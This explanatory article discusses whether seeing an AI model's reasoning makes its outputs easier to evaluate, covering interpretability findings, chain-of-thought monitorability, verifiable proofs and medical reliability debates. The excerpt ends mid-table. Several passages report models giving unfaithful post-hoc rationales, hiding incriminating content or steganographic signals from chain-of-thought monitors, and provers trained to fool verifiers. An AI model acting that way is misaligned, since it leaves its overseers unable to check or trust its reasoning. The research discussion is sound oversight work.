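# Explainability versus opacity: whether seeing an AI model's reasoning makes its outputs easier to evaluate and trust

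## What it means to inspect a model

Explainability is the degree to which a person can find out why an AI system gave a particular output. A system is opaque when the person judging its output cannot follow how the system reached it. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, are opaque in this sense, and people disagree about how much that matters. Some think nobody should rely on a conclusion without seeing the reasons for it. Others think a good track record is reason enough to rely on a source, regardless of how it works internally.

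A medical example helps clarify what it could mean to see a model's reasons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave a patient's notes to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from the AI company Anthropic. The patient was 32 years old and 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which one other symptom the doctor should ask about, the model answered "visual disturbances". A doctor who sees only this answer must rely on her own knowledge to accept or reject it.

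The model also wrote a rationale, which was that the notes strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy, and that disturbed vision is a warning sign that the disorder is getting worse. This rationale is a post-hoc explanation because the model produced it after the answer.

The researchers then looked inside the model and found activity that represented pre-eclampsia, although the word appears nowhere in the notes. The pregnancy contributed most to that activity, followed by the blood pressure and then the other findings. The researchers also found activity for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which the written rationale leaves out. When they suppressed the pre-eclampsia activity, the model's preferred question changed to one about decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders. Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook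 case and warn that it does not justify using such answers without a doctor. But the case shows that an answer, a rationale and an internal readout can carry different information about the same decision.

### Why models are opaque

Complexity is one cause of opacity. Nobody programmed the steps that lead the model from those notes to pre-eclampsia. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains that a model learns its own strategies during training, that these are encoded in the billions of computations behind every word it writes, and that they arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

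The other cause is secrecy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared how much of a model's reasoning before it answers the large providers let customers see. Anthropic offered the raw text, a summary, or neither. OpenAI offered only summaries. Google displayed the full text in one of its consoles but sent software developers only a cryptographic signature. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that providers have reasons to withhold the raw text, since rivals could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer omits. Providers can also keep a model's design secret. Press reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a "looped" architecture that lets it reason more without writing anything down, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

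Disclosing a model would end the secrecy around it but would not make it any less complex. Anyone can download an open-weight model and print out every number in it, but they could not tell from reading those numbers how the model works.

### What a model writes down and what it doesn't

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To produce each token, the network runs once through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives, called activations, and passes the results to the next layer. One complete run is called a forward pass. At the end of the pass, the model selects a token and adds it to the text, and the next pass begins with the longer text.

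Information inside the network travels only from lower layers to higher ones. A later pass can use activations from earlier positions in the text, but it can't send a result from a high layer back to a low one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a result can return to the lower layers only as a written token. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can hold therefore has to pass through the text, which the model uses as working memory. A shorter calculation can take place entirely within the layers, without being written out.

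How much fits into one pass? Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It wrote "Austin" straight away. Inside that one pass they found activity for Texas, which then combined with activity for "capital". When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". So the model had taken a genuine intermediate step, and a reader of the output would never have seen it. (They also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin running alongside.)

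Developers now train models to do much of their reasoning in writing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn, through rewards during training, to produce a long chain of thought, the intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Korbak and colleagues argue that this text may be informative because models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks and tend to do so on easier ones. They have less trust in the tendency, which further training could weaken.

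Even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning, the text can omit a factor that affected its answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, describe a model that must convert a patient's laboratory values into familiar units in writing before it can reach a diagnosis. The patient's age can then affect the decision within a single forward pass, so someone who reads all of the text still won't learn that age mattered. The share of reasoning that models don't write down also seems to be growing. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's finding that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete with no chain of thought "is greatly expanded".

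### Four levels of access

What a reader can conclude depends on which material the reader has. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels, in order of distance from the computation:

1. Internal computation, meaning the activations and the causal paths through them.
2. The raw reasoning trace, which is every token the model writes before its final answer.
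3. The processed trace, a summary or filtered version that the provider releases in place of the raw one.
4. The user-facing explanation, which is whatever the interface or report finally presents.

The raw trace leaves out any computation the model finishes within a single forward pass. It may also misrepresent the rest, and Davies and Bearman list three ways this can happen. The model may settle on an answer early and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra forward passes that writing provides, but use them for computation that has little to do with the words it writes. Or it may encode information in its word choice or word order that an ordinary reader cannot detect, which researchers call steganography.

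A summary can strip out hedging, backtracking and self-correction. Suppose the raw trace on the pregnant patient went back and forth between pre-eclampsia and gallstones before settling. A doctor would want to know about that wavering, but a tidy summary might leave it out. A summary can also add coherence the original lacked or a claim it never supported. The user-facing explanation is further shaped by the aims of clarity, compliance with company policy and persuasion. Li and colleagues ran their experiments only on internal computation and raw traces, so the losses they describe in summaries and user-facing explanations are reasonable to expect but were not measured.

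Raw activations mean nothing to a human reader, so the level nearest the computation is not simply the best one to inspect. To get their readout, Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable replacement model that approximates the original, labelled its components by looking at the texts that activate them, and traced how the components influence one another. They report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there they recovered only a small fraction of the mechanism. Such a readout is itself an explanation, and it can also be wrong.

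Most people also can't choose how closely they inspect a model. A hospital that buys access to a closed model will usually work with processed traces and user-facing explanations. Some outside evaluators get more access. Davies and Bearman report that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, received raw chains of thought from several developers under agreed terms.

### Faithful, plausible, monitorable

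An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a system in which one component makes decisions and another, trained on explanations written by people, explains them. In a hospital, the explanations would read like a doctor's, but nothing in the training would tie them to what the deciding component did.

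An explanation can also be faithful to a model's computation but unsatisfying to most readers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, it partly relies on a component that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same component active when the model fills in the year of a journal citation. This account describes how the model does the sum more faithfully than "carry the one" would.

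Plausibility depends on the reader, so a reader's satisfaction can't establish that an explanation is faithful. That requires a test the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires such a test of any explanation of a model, and cites explanation methods that weren't describing the model, since their output stayed the same after researchers scrambled its learned numbers. The pre-eclampsia readout did face such a test. If the answer had stayed the same when researchers suppressed the activity, that would have counted against the readout. Faithfulness can also be partial, since an explanation can capture some of what drove an output and miss the rest.

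Monitorability, a more practical notion, is how well a given reader, human or machine, can detect a stated property from the material shown. The property might be that the model cheated on a test, or that a patient's age influenced a diagnosis. A trace's monitorability therefore depends on both the reader and the property. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways it can fail. The text may lack the information, the text may present it in a form nobody can follow, or the reader may get it wrong even when the text states it clearly.

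That last failure has nothing to do with faithfulness. Li and colleagues report that a panel of AI judges unanimously approved a coherent but technically wrong analysis of a software flaw. They also report a separate study in which a monitor caught every answer in a small test set that a supposed expert's endorsement had swayed, even though nobody had established that the written reasoning was faithful.

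Monitorability also varies between models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it is lower in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

### Checking the argument and checking the reasoner

Much of the disagreement about explanations comes from people using them to answer different questions. Some people want to know whether the stated reasons are good, and others whether those reasons led the model to its answer.

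A mathematical proof shows the difference between a valid argument and an accurate account of how a model reached its answer. If every line follows from the lines before it, the theorem holds, and a mathematician or a proof-checking program can establish this from the page alone. The proof is equally good if the model guessed the result and constructed the proof backwards, although it is then a false account of how the model got there. An accurate account can also be worthless as an argument. "I chose C because a professor endorsed it" may truthfully describe how the model chose its answer without showing that C is correct.

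Most arguments are less complete than proofs, so users often have reason to care how a model produced them. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot directly compute, and told it what answer a person had reached by hand. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but internally it had worked backward from the suggested answer to find the intermediate value that would produce it when multiplied by 5. Readers who can't check the cosine with a calculator have to trust that step, so it matters a great deal to them how the model arrived at it.

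A rationale lets a reader check only part of a diagnosis. Any obstetrician can confirm that disturbed vision is a warning sign in pre-eclampsia, but the rationale doesn't show how the model weighed the evidence to conclude that the notes "strongly" suggest the condition. It may also fail to reveal errors the model would make with other patients. Suppose the model gave pregnancy so much weight that it would propose pre-eclampsia for a pregnant woman with gallstones. Nobody tested this, but its rationale for the present patient could be flawless and give no hint of the problem. Using the model for other patients means relying on how it reasons, and a sound argument in one case is only weak evidence that it reasons well in general.

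### Trust, and four views of how to earn it

People's trust in a system can differ from how much trust it deserves, which depends on how often it is right and how it goes wrong. A fluent explanation can increase people's trust without making the system more trustworthy, and the result is overreliance, which means accepting an output when it is wrong. A useful explanation must therefore be able to lower trust as well as raise it. But an awkward explanation can lead a doctor to abandon a correct answer. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue because building a system to convince readers is a different goal from helping them judge it. Korbak and colleagues worry that an innocent-looking chain of thought can give a false sense of safety, since the model could have done the damaging part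 of its reasoning without writing it down.

People who accept all of these distinctions still part ways over what to ask of an AI system. There are roughly four positions:

- Shown reasons make a conclusion checkable, so a system should give its reasons whether or not they record how it reached the conclusion.
- Tested reliability is enough, and a system with a good record on relevant cases deserves trust even if nobody can follow its workings.
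- For decisions that matter, people should use interpretable models, whose own working is simple enough to read, and stop explaining opaque ones after the fact.
- A language model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence about the model, and worth reading and protecting as long as nobody mistakes it for a full account.

These positions differ on three factual questions. The first is whether a model's stated reasons match what it computes. A poor match would weaken the case for written reasoning as evidence far more than the case for checkable arguments. The second is whether researchers can find in a model's internal activity what the text leaves out. If they can do so dependably, opacity caused by complexity starts to look curable, and giving up powerful models for readable ones becomes harder to justify. The third is whether explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones.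 If explanations mostly make people more confident, a record of tested performance looks like a better basis for trust. The case for interpretable models also depends on how much performance is lost by making a model readable.

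## The case that shown reasoning makes a conclusion easier to check

People asked computers to justify their advice long before language models existed. In the 1970s and early 1980s, researchers built expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to problems such as choosing a drug dose. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) argued that people come to trust such a system partly because its results are good and partly because it explains clearly how it derived them. He compared this to a medical consultation, in which a physician asks whether the specialist considered some factor, or how much a particular finding mattered, and expects an answer based on sound medicine. Swartout thought most physicians would reject a program that only took in data and returned a prescription.

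Swartout tried out his ideas on the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at doses not far above the effective one. The program could already translate its own code into English. If a patient had too much calcium in the blood, it would report that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, but it could not explain why calcium was a reason to give less of the drug. Its programmers had known why, but they left the reason out because the program ran without it. His earlier paper, *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

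Swartout's new system, also called XPLAIN, wrote the advisor's code from a store of medical facts and general principles of treatment, and it recorded how it used them. One principle was to reduce the dose whenever the patient has a condition that causes the same dangerous change as extra digitalis. High calcium qualifies because, like digitalis, it makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from the natural pacemaker. A doctor can evaluate and dispute that reason more easily than the number 0.75 alone.

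Stating the principle also exposed a mistake. The old program assumed that myxedema, a thyroid disease, makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. Swartout found that this rule didn't fit the principle, went back to the medical literature, and learned that the disease slows the kidneys' removal of the drug, so digitalis builds up in the body. The dose should be cautious under either explanation, so a doctor who saw only the program's recommendations might never have suspected that the rule behind them was wrong.

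### What a reader can do with reasons

Someone given a conclusion without the reasoning behind it can accept or reject it based only on what she already thinks of the source or the answer. Otherwise she has to work the problem out herself, and then the conclusion has saved her no effort.

A reader who can see the reasoning can check each premise against what she knows, or look it up, and ask whether each step follows from the ones before. If the fourth step of ten is wrong, she can keep the first three and redo the rest. She can also notice that something is missing. Swartout describes a program that advises waiting three hours and then giving 0.25 mg of digitalis. If the advice arrives at 11 at night, following it exactly means waking the patient at two in the morning. Digitalis stays in the body for a long time, so a few hours make little difference, and a doctor who can see that nothing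 medical depends on the exact time will probably give the drug earlier. Programmers could have added sleeping hours to the rules, but Swartout suspected that this approach would lead to a program containing more knowledge about hospital procedure than about digitalis.

Whatever went on inside the computer, a doctor can check the claim that high calcium endangers the heart in the same way digitalis does, just as a reader can check a mathematical proof. But a successful check supports only this dose for this patient.

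A reader can only notice a missing consideration if she already knows about it. When Claude explained its question about the pregnant patient, it left out gallbladder disease, and a doctor who hadn't thought of that either would have found nothing wrong. And if checking ten steps takes as long as solving the problem, the reader might as well solve it, so the argument is strongest for problems whose answers are much harder to find than to check.

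In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun, who worked at Ought, an organisation developing an AI research assistant, distinguished supervising an AI system's outcomes from supervising its process. Supervising outcomes means adjusting the whole system until its final results score well, while supervising process means building the system from steps that people understand and checking those steps. For instance, to find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system might search for studies and check whether each one was a randomised trial, whether its participants resembled that person, and how likely it was to be biased. A reader can dispute any of those findings separately.

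Stuhlmüller and Byun preferred process partly because some questions have no outcomes to learn from, at least not in time. Nobody can wait thirty years to score a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects before deciding whether to use it, and much of policy and theoretical research has the same problem. People can still reach confident conclusions without a record of similar cases. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Stuhlmüller and Byun also feared that, for a capable system trained on some measure of success, corrupting the measure would eventually be easier than succeeding. They conceded that training a whole system on results can almost always do better on any single metric, and that this approach had outperformed the structured systems people once built for vision and language.

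### How much a reader gains

Suppose a model's arguments have ten steps, each step is right 98% of the time, errors occur independently, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. The probability that a whole argument is sound is then 0.98^10, or about 82%, so about 183 of every 1,000 such arguments would be flawed.

A reader who catches 70% of the flawed arguments and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones accepts 776 sound arguments and 55 flawed ones, so she can be about 93% sure of any argument she accepts. If the model writes so persuasively that she catches only 10% of the flawed arguments, she accepts 165 of them and the figure falls to about 82%, hardly higher than before she read any of the arguments.

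| Share of flawed arguments the reader catches | Flawed arguments she passes, out of 183 | Chance that an argument she passes is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 174 | 81.7% |
| 10% | 165 | 82.5% |
| 70% | 55 | 93.4% |
| 99% | 2 | 99.8% |

Before the reader inspects an argument, the odds that it is sound are 817 to 183, or about 4.5 to 1. By Bayes' rule, when an argument passes her inspection, those odds are multiplied by the share of sound arguments she passes divided by the share of flawed ones she passes. She passes 95% of sound arguments, so if she catches 70% of flawed ones, the multiplier is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. If she catches 10%, it is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If she catches 5%, it is exactly 1, and her approval carries no information because she rejects sound and flawed arguments equally often. Seeing the reasoning therefore helps her only to the extent that she can find errors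 in it, and a model can make errors harder to find by writing well.

Longer arguments are also less likely to be sound. An argument of a hundred steps, each still 98% reliable, is sound only 13% of the time. If the reader with the 70% catch rate passes it, the chance that it is right is still only about one in three. Only experiments on people can determine how many errors real readers catch.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

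Researchers have tried to train better checkers and to train models to write solutions that are easier to check.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained verifiers, which are models that score another model's solutions to mathematics problems. The usual method rewarded a verifier for predicting whether the final answer was right. As *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) points out, this also rewards it for approving bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. Lightman and colleagues instead had people mark every step of a solution and trained the verifier to predict those marks.

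They then compared the methods by asking each verifier to pick the best of 500 solutions to a problem, with a large verifier replacing the human markers. The verifiers trained on steps did better at every quantity of training data, and *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* puts the improvement at about 8%. Lucky answers don't fully explain the result. In one version of the experiment, the same large verifier judged whole solutions instead of single steps, which should screen out many of the lucky ones. This worked better than checking final answers, but not as well as judging each step. Knowing where a solution went wrong, as well as whether it did, seems to help. Under the formal definitions in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* (2025), a learner under process supervision receives the reward for each step, while a learner under outcome supervision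 receives only the sum of those rewards.

Step marking was expensive, however, and it has not displaced outcome rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes outcome rewards as common in mathematics and coding, where they are easy to collect and scale well as long as a program can check the answer. Rewards for individual steps are harder to collect, and a model can exploit them more easily if they are badly specified. Developers can also check steps once the system is in use. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about financial reports and includes a checker for the intermediate arithmetic and the sources of the cited figures. Like most users, the checker does not have access to the correct answer.

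In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of model against one another to produce solutions that are clear and easy to check, a property they call legibility. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect ones that would fool it. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

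The researchers also asked people to judge the solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The first result is good evidence that a developer can train a model to be easier for people to check. The second shows that training can also deliberately produce persuasive prose like that in the worked example. A reader can't be sure which kind of training produced a solution, so the benefit depends on developers choosing to release the helpful prover. The method also needs problems with known answers, because the verifier has to learn what a correct solution looks like. The forecasts and policy questions that interested Stuhlmüller and Byun usually have no known answers.

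Two years later, capable models still don't reliably write clearly. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports complaints that the 712 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 were badly written. He adds that early versions of human proofs were often no better. He thinks Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model, though Claude may not be as good at finding them.

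### Proofs that a machine can check

A badly written mathematical argument can still be fully checkable. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. This takes so many steps that the checking is done by computer. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write both a theorem and its proof. A core program called the kernel then tests whether the proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and the theorems already established. The test is the same regardless of who wrote the proof or how they found it.

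Nobody could follow how AI found some of the proofs of 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents worked on the equations that govern fluid flow. The agents proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unbounded speeds in a finite time. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote around 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. Reading that much nonstop at a normal pace would take a person several centuries. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. In the terms of the worked example, Lean's catch rate is close to 100%, even for a very long argument.

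The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a similar case. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. Under the hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT needs time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is a fixed positive number. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also by Fortnow, explains that OpenAI's system found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and that OpenAI published it with a Lean proof. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Cook (2026) reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. People who had no access to the model's search could still improve its argument.

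People still have to check what a theorem means after a computer has verified its proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates this question from whether the proof is valid, which is all the kernel checks. Somebody has to read the formal statement and compare it with what the mathematicians intended. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, although for a somewhat weaker bound than the one in the paper. He also found that the algorithm that achieves the paper's bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result therefore won't make 3-SAT software faster in practice, even though someone who heard only that a computer had verified a faster algorithm might expect it to.

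The Navier–Stokes statement needs the same care, because a reader has to look at it to know which version a given Lean file proves. The official prize problem has several versions, and OpenAI's system proved the ones that allow an outside force. A proof for a fluid with no outside force came in November, and Tao (2026) announced it in a list of new results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

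The formal proof may also differ from the version that people read. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to its written proof. It also argues that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation from mathematical prose into Lean, because prose is ambiguous. The theorem still holds because the Lean proof establishes it, but a mathematician who reads the written proof to learn why the fluid's speed blows up can't assume that Lean has checked that explanation. This mismatch resembles the gap between an answer and a rationale produced afterward.

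Anyone who relies on a proof checker must also trust the checker. Lean's guide groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with proofs that might be written to deceive. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation and confirms that it proves that statement. Even so, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records a fix for a bug that would have let a malicious program get a false theorem past both the kernel and comparator.

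The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote in Lean shows how much work this division of labour can save. According to Anthropic, the proof is about 13 million lines long, and most of them are machine-written. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been formalising the theorem himself, looked for signs of cheating. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he had an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and that it flagged roughly 100. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and comparator confirmed that it proved the intended statement.

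A reader can check every step of an argument and still not understand it. Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours on a difficult handwritten proof until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his supervisor stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He understood the result only years later, after helping to write a different proof of it.

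### Why most advice has no such checker

Even in mathematics, putting an argument into a form that Lean can check may take far more work than writing it for people. The ratio of the formal proof's length to the human one's is called the de Bruijn factor, and *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) suggests that it is very large for theoretical computer science. In the post, Fortnow describes a step in a well-known proof that relies on a computer being able to carry out a few simple operations on strings of bits reasonably quickly. He left this out of his own exposition because he considers it "painfully obviously true", yet it is very complicated to formalise. AI is quickly reducing the work involved. Before he had published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a much harder result of the same general kind.

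Easier formalisation won't do the same for medicine or policy. Lean can check a theorem because mathematicians have agreed on the definitions and axioms from which it must follow. Whether a patient's notes "strongly suggest" pre-eclampsia depends instead on how often women with those findings turn out to have the disorder, whether somebody measured the blood pressure properly, and how seriously to take the alternatives. A doctor could write all this out as a formal argument, and a computer could confirm that the conclusion followed, but the premises might still be false. In policy, people may also disagree about which results would be good.

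Software can check parts of such advice. In one of Swartout's examples, the patient's calcium level is 13, the threshold is 11, and the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. Software can confirm the comparison and the multiplication, and perhaps also that a cited study contains the figure attributed to it. But someone who knows the medicine has to judge whether high calcium is a good reason to lower the dose. The old program's error about myxedema was also a medical one, so checking only the arithmetic would not have caught it.

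For those parts of an argument, the reader again has to rely on her own ability to find errors, and in some fields she can't easily learn how good it is. To find out whether she catches 70% of flawed arguments or 10%, someone has to test her on arguments whose flaws are already known. A teaching hospital can build such a test from old cases with confirmed diagnoses. Forecasters of events thirty years away have few comparable cases, so a reader who finds such a forecast convincing has little way of knowing how reliable her judgment is.

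## The case that tested reliability is enough

A teaching hospital can test an AI system on the same old cases it uses to test its doctors. Some philosophers argue that if the system gets nearly all of them right, doctors can rely on it without following its reasoning.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019, in answer to people like Swartout, who expected a medical program to justify its advice as a specialist would. London thought this expectation fits structural engineering better than medicine. Engineers understand materials and loads well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand, and can explain their choices in those terms. Doctors often know much less about why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and have prescribed lithium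 to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) rejects London's conclusion but adds examples used by other writers on his side, including penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy.

Doctors' judgment can be as opaque as an AI model's. A patient is often older or sicker than the people in a drug's trials, and the doctor has to guess how much that matters. She may not be able to say what her guess is based on, and an equally qualified colleague might guess differently.

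London also argued that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Only a series of clinical trials showed this theory was false. Similar reasoning led doctors to give women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants. Researchers also had reasons to expect that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped a trial of the supplements early because the people taking them developed lung cancer and died more often than those who were not.

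London concluded that where people know little about causes, validated accuracy should matter more than explanation. A less accurate model leads to more missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. He wrote that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for those harms.

He thought hospitals should trust a system, however high its score, only for the specific tasks on which someone has validated it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. In his view, developers should test it on data from varied settings and look for conditions where its accuracy breaks down. They should then compare it with current care in a trial that measures outcomes that matter to patients, and keep checking it after hospitals adopt it.

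The medical examples are good evidence for testing treatments whatever the theory behind them, but weaker evidence that explanations add little after testing. Swartout found the Digitalis Advisor's mistake about myxedema by examining the principle behind the rule, and a test of outcomes might never have revealed it. London's rule also suits a system with one task. A hospital can run a trial of software that reads mammograms, but Claude 3.5 Haiku will respond to almost any medical question, and nobody can run a trial for each one.

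### Judging reliability from outside

The philosopher Juan Durán has developed the idea into a general theory, computational reliabilism. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) contrasts it with justification by transparency. On the transparency view, someone is justified in believing an output if she has been shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at it and has reason to think that account is correct. On Durán's view, she is justified if and only if a reliable system produced the output. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. This requires a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, not just a good score on past ones.

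Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so Durán relies on what he calls reliability indicators. He sorts them into three types:

- Technical performance covers accuracy and error rates, how the developers collected and handled the data, how well the system copes with new kinds of data, and whether similar methods have succeeded or failed before.
- Computer-based scientific practice covers whether the system makes proper use of scientific concepts, theories and expert knowledge.
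- The social construction of reliability covers what happens when other people examine the results, for instance by replicating them, debating them or running clinical trials.

Durán points out that people already judge microscopes this way. They rely on the optics behind the design, the user's skill, and a scientific community able to settle disputes about what the instrument shows.

His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19 symptoms. Someone who wanted transparency would look at the system's map of relationships between drugs, genes and diseases. The map shows that baricitinib inhibits a protein linked to the virus's entry into cells and gives reasons to prefer the drug to several others. A reliabilist would instead ask, among other things, how well the system's search method has performed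 elsewhere.

Durán does not think accuracy alone makes a model reliable. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals by their faces. It was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable because what counts as a crime depends on law and society, and the network used no theory of why people commit crimes.

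Durán argues that transparency would not have helped here, because it is circular to justify an output by citing the functions that computed it. This conclusion seems hasty. If a reader learned that a network had classified a man as a criminal because of the curve of his mouth, she would have an excellent reason to ignore the classification. Durán could fairly reply that her reason depends partly on what she knows about crime, but she would also need to know what the network had used. That was obvious with Wu and Zhang's network, since its only inputs were images of faces, but it is much less obvious when a model learns from thousands of medical records.

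Durán also leaves open how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, so two experts could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is reliable enough to use.

### The asthma patients

People on both sides of the debate cite a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. A neural network was better than the alternatives at predicting which pneumonia patients would die, but it ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept their recorded death rate low.

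Caruana and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer a model that people could read, even if it was somewhat less accurate. A hospital that used the network to decide who needed intensive care might have denied that care to the asthma patients it was keeping alive. With a readable model, doctors could see what it had learned about asthma and correct it.

London thought the network had made no mistake. It had learned who was likely to die with normal hospital care, and asthma patients really were less likely to die with that care. The error would be to use its ranking to predict who would die without it.

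Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die in intensive care and 10% of other patients die on an ordinary ward, but that 20% of asthma patients would die on the ward. The records contain only the first two figures. A model that ranks asthma patients as lower risk is right as long as they still go to intensive care. If the hospital acts on the ranking and moves them to the ward, their death rate quadruples.

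Caruana's reading doesn't show how many similar patterns a reader would miss. The asthma result stood out because doctors already knew it was odd. But as London pointed out, every patient's recorded outcome depends partly on treatment, and patients with other conditions also receive different levels of care. Correcting the asthma figure would leave any less surprising distortions in place.

London's reading doesn't explain how the hospital would have discovered that it was asking the wrong question. "Predict who will die of pneumonia" could mean predicting who will die under the usual care or who would die without intensive care. If the hospital had tested the network on more of its own records, the network would have passed, because asthma patients in those records also survived more often. Testing the second question directly would have meant withholding intensive care from people who needed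 it. London could rightly reply that a careful hospital would have considered what its data could support before running any test, but looking at what a model has learned is one of the easier ways to prompt that thought.

### A trial of AI in breast cancer screening

For years, supporters of London's position had few large trials to cite, but they now have one from Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first rated each mammogram's risk, and one radiologist read those rated low-risk while two read those rated high-risk. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

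The researchers then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening was due or within two years of the last one.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% (338 of 420) | 73.8% (262 of 355) |
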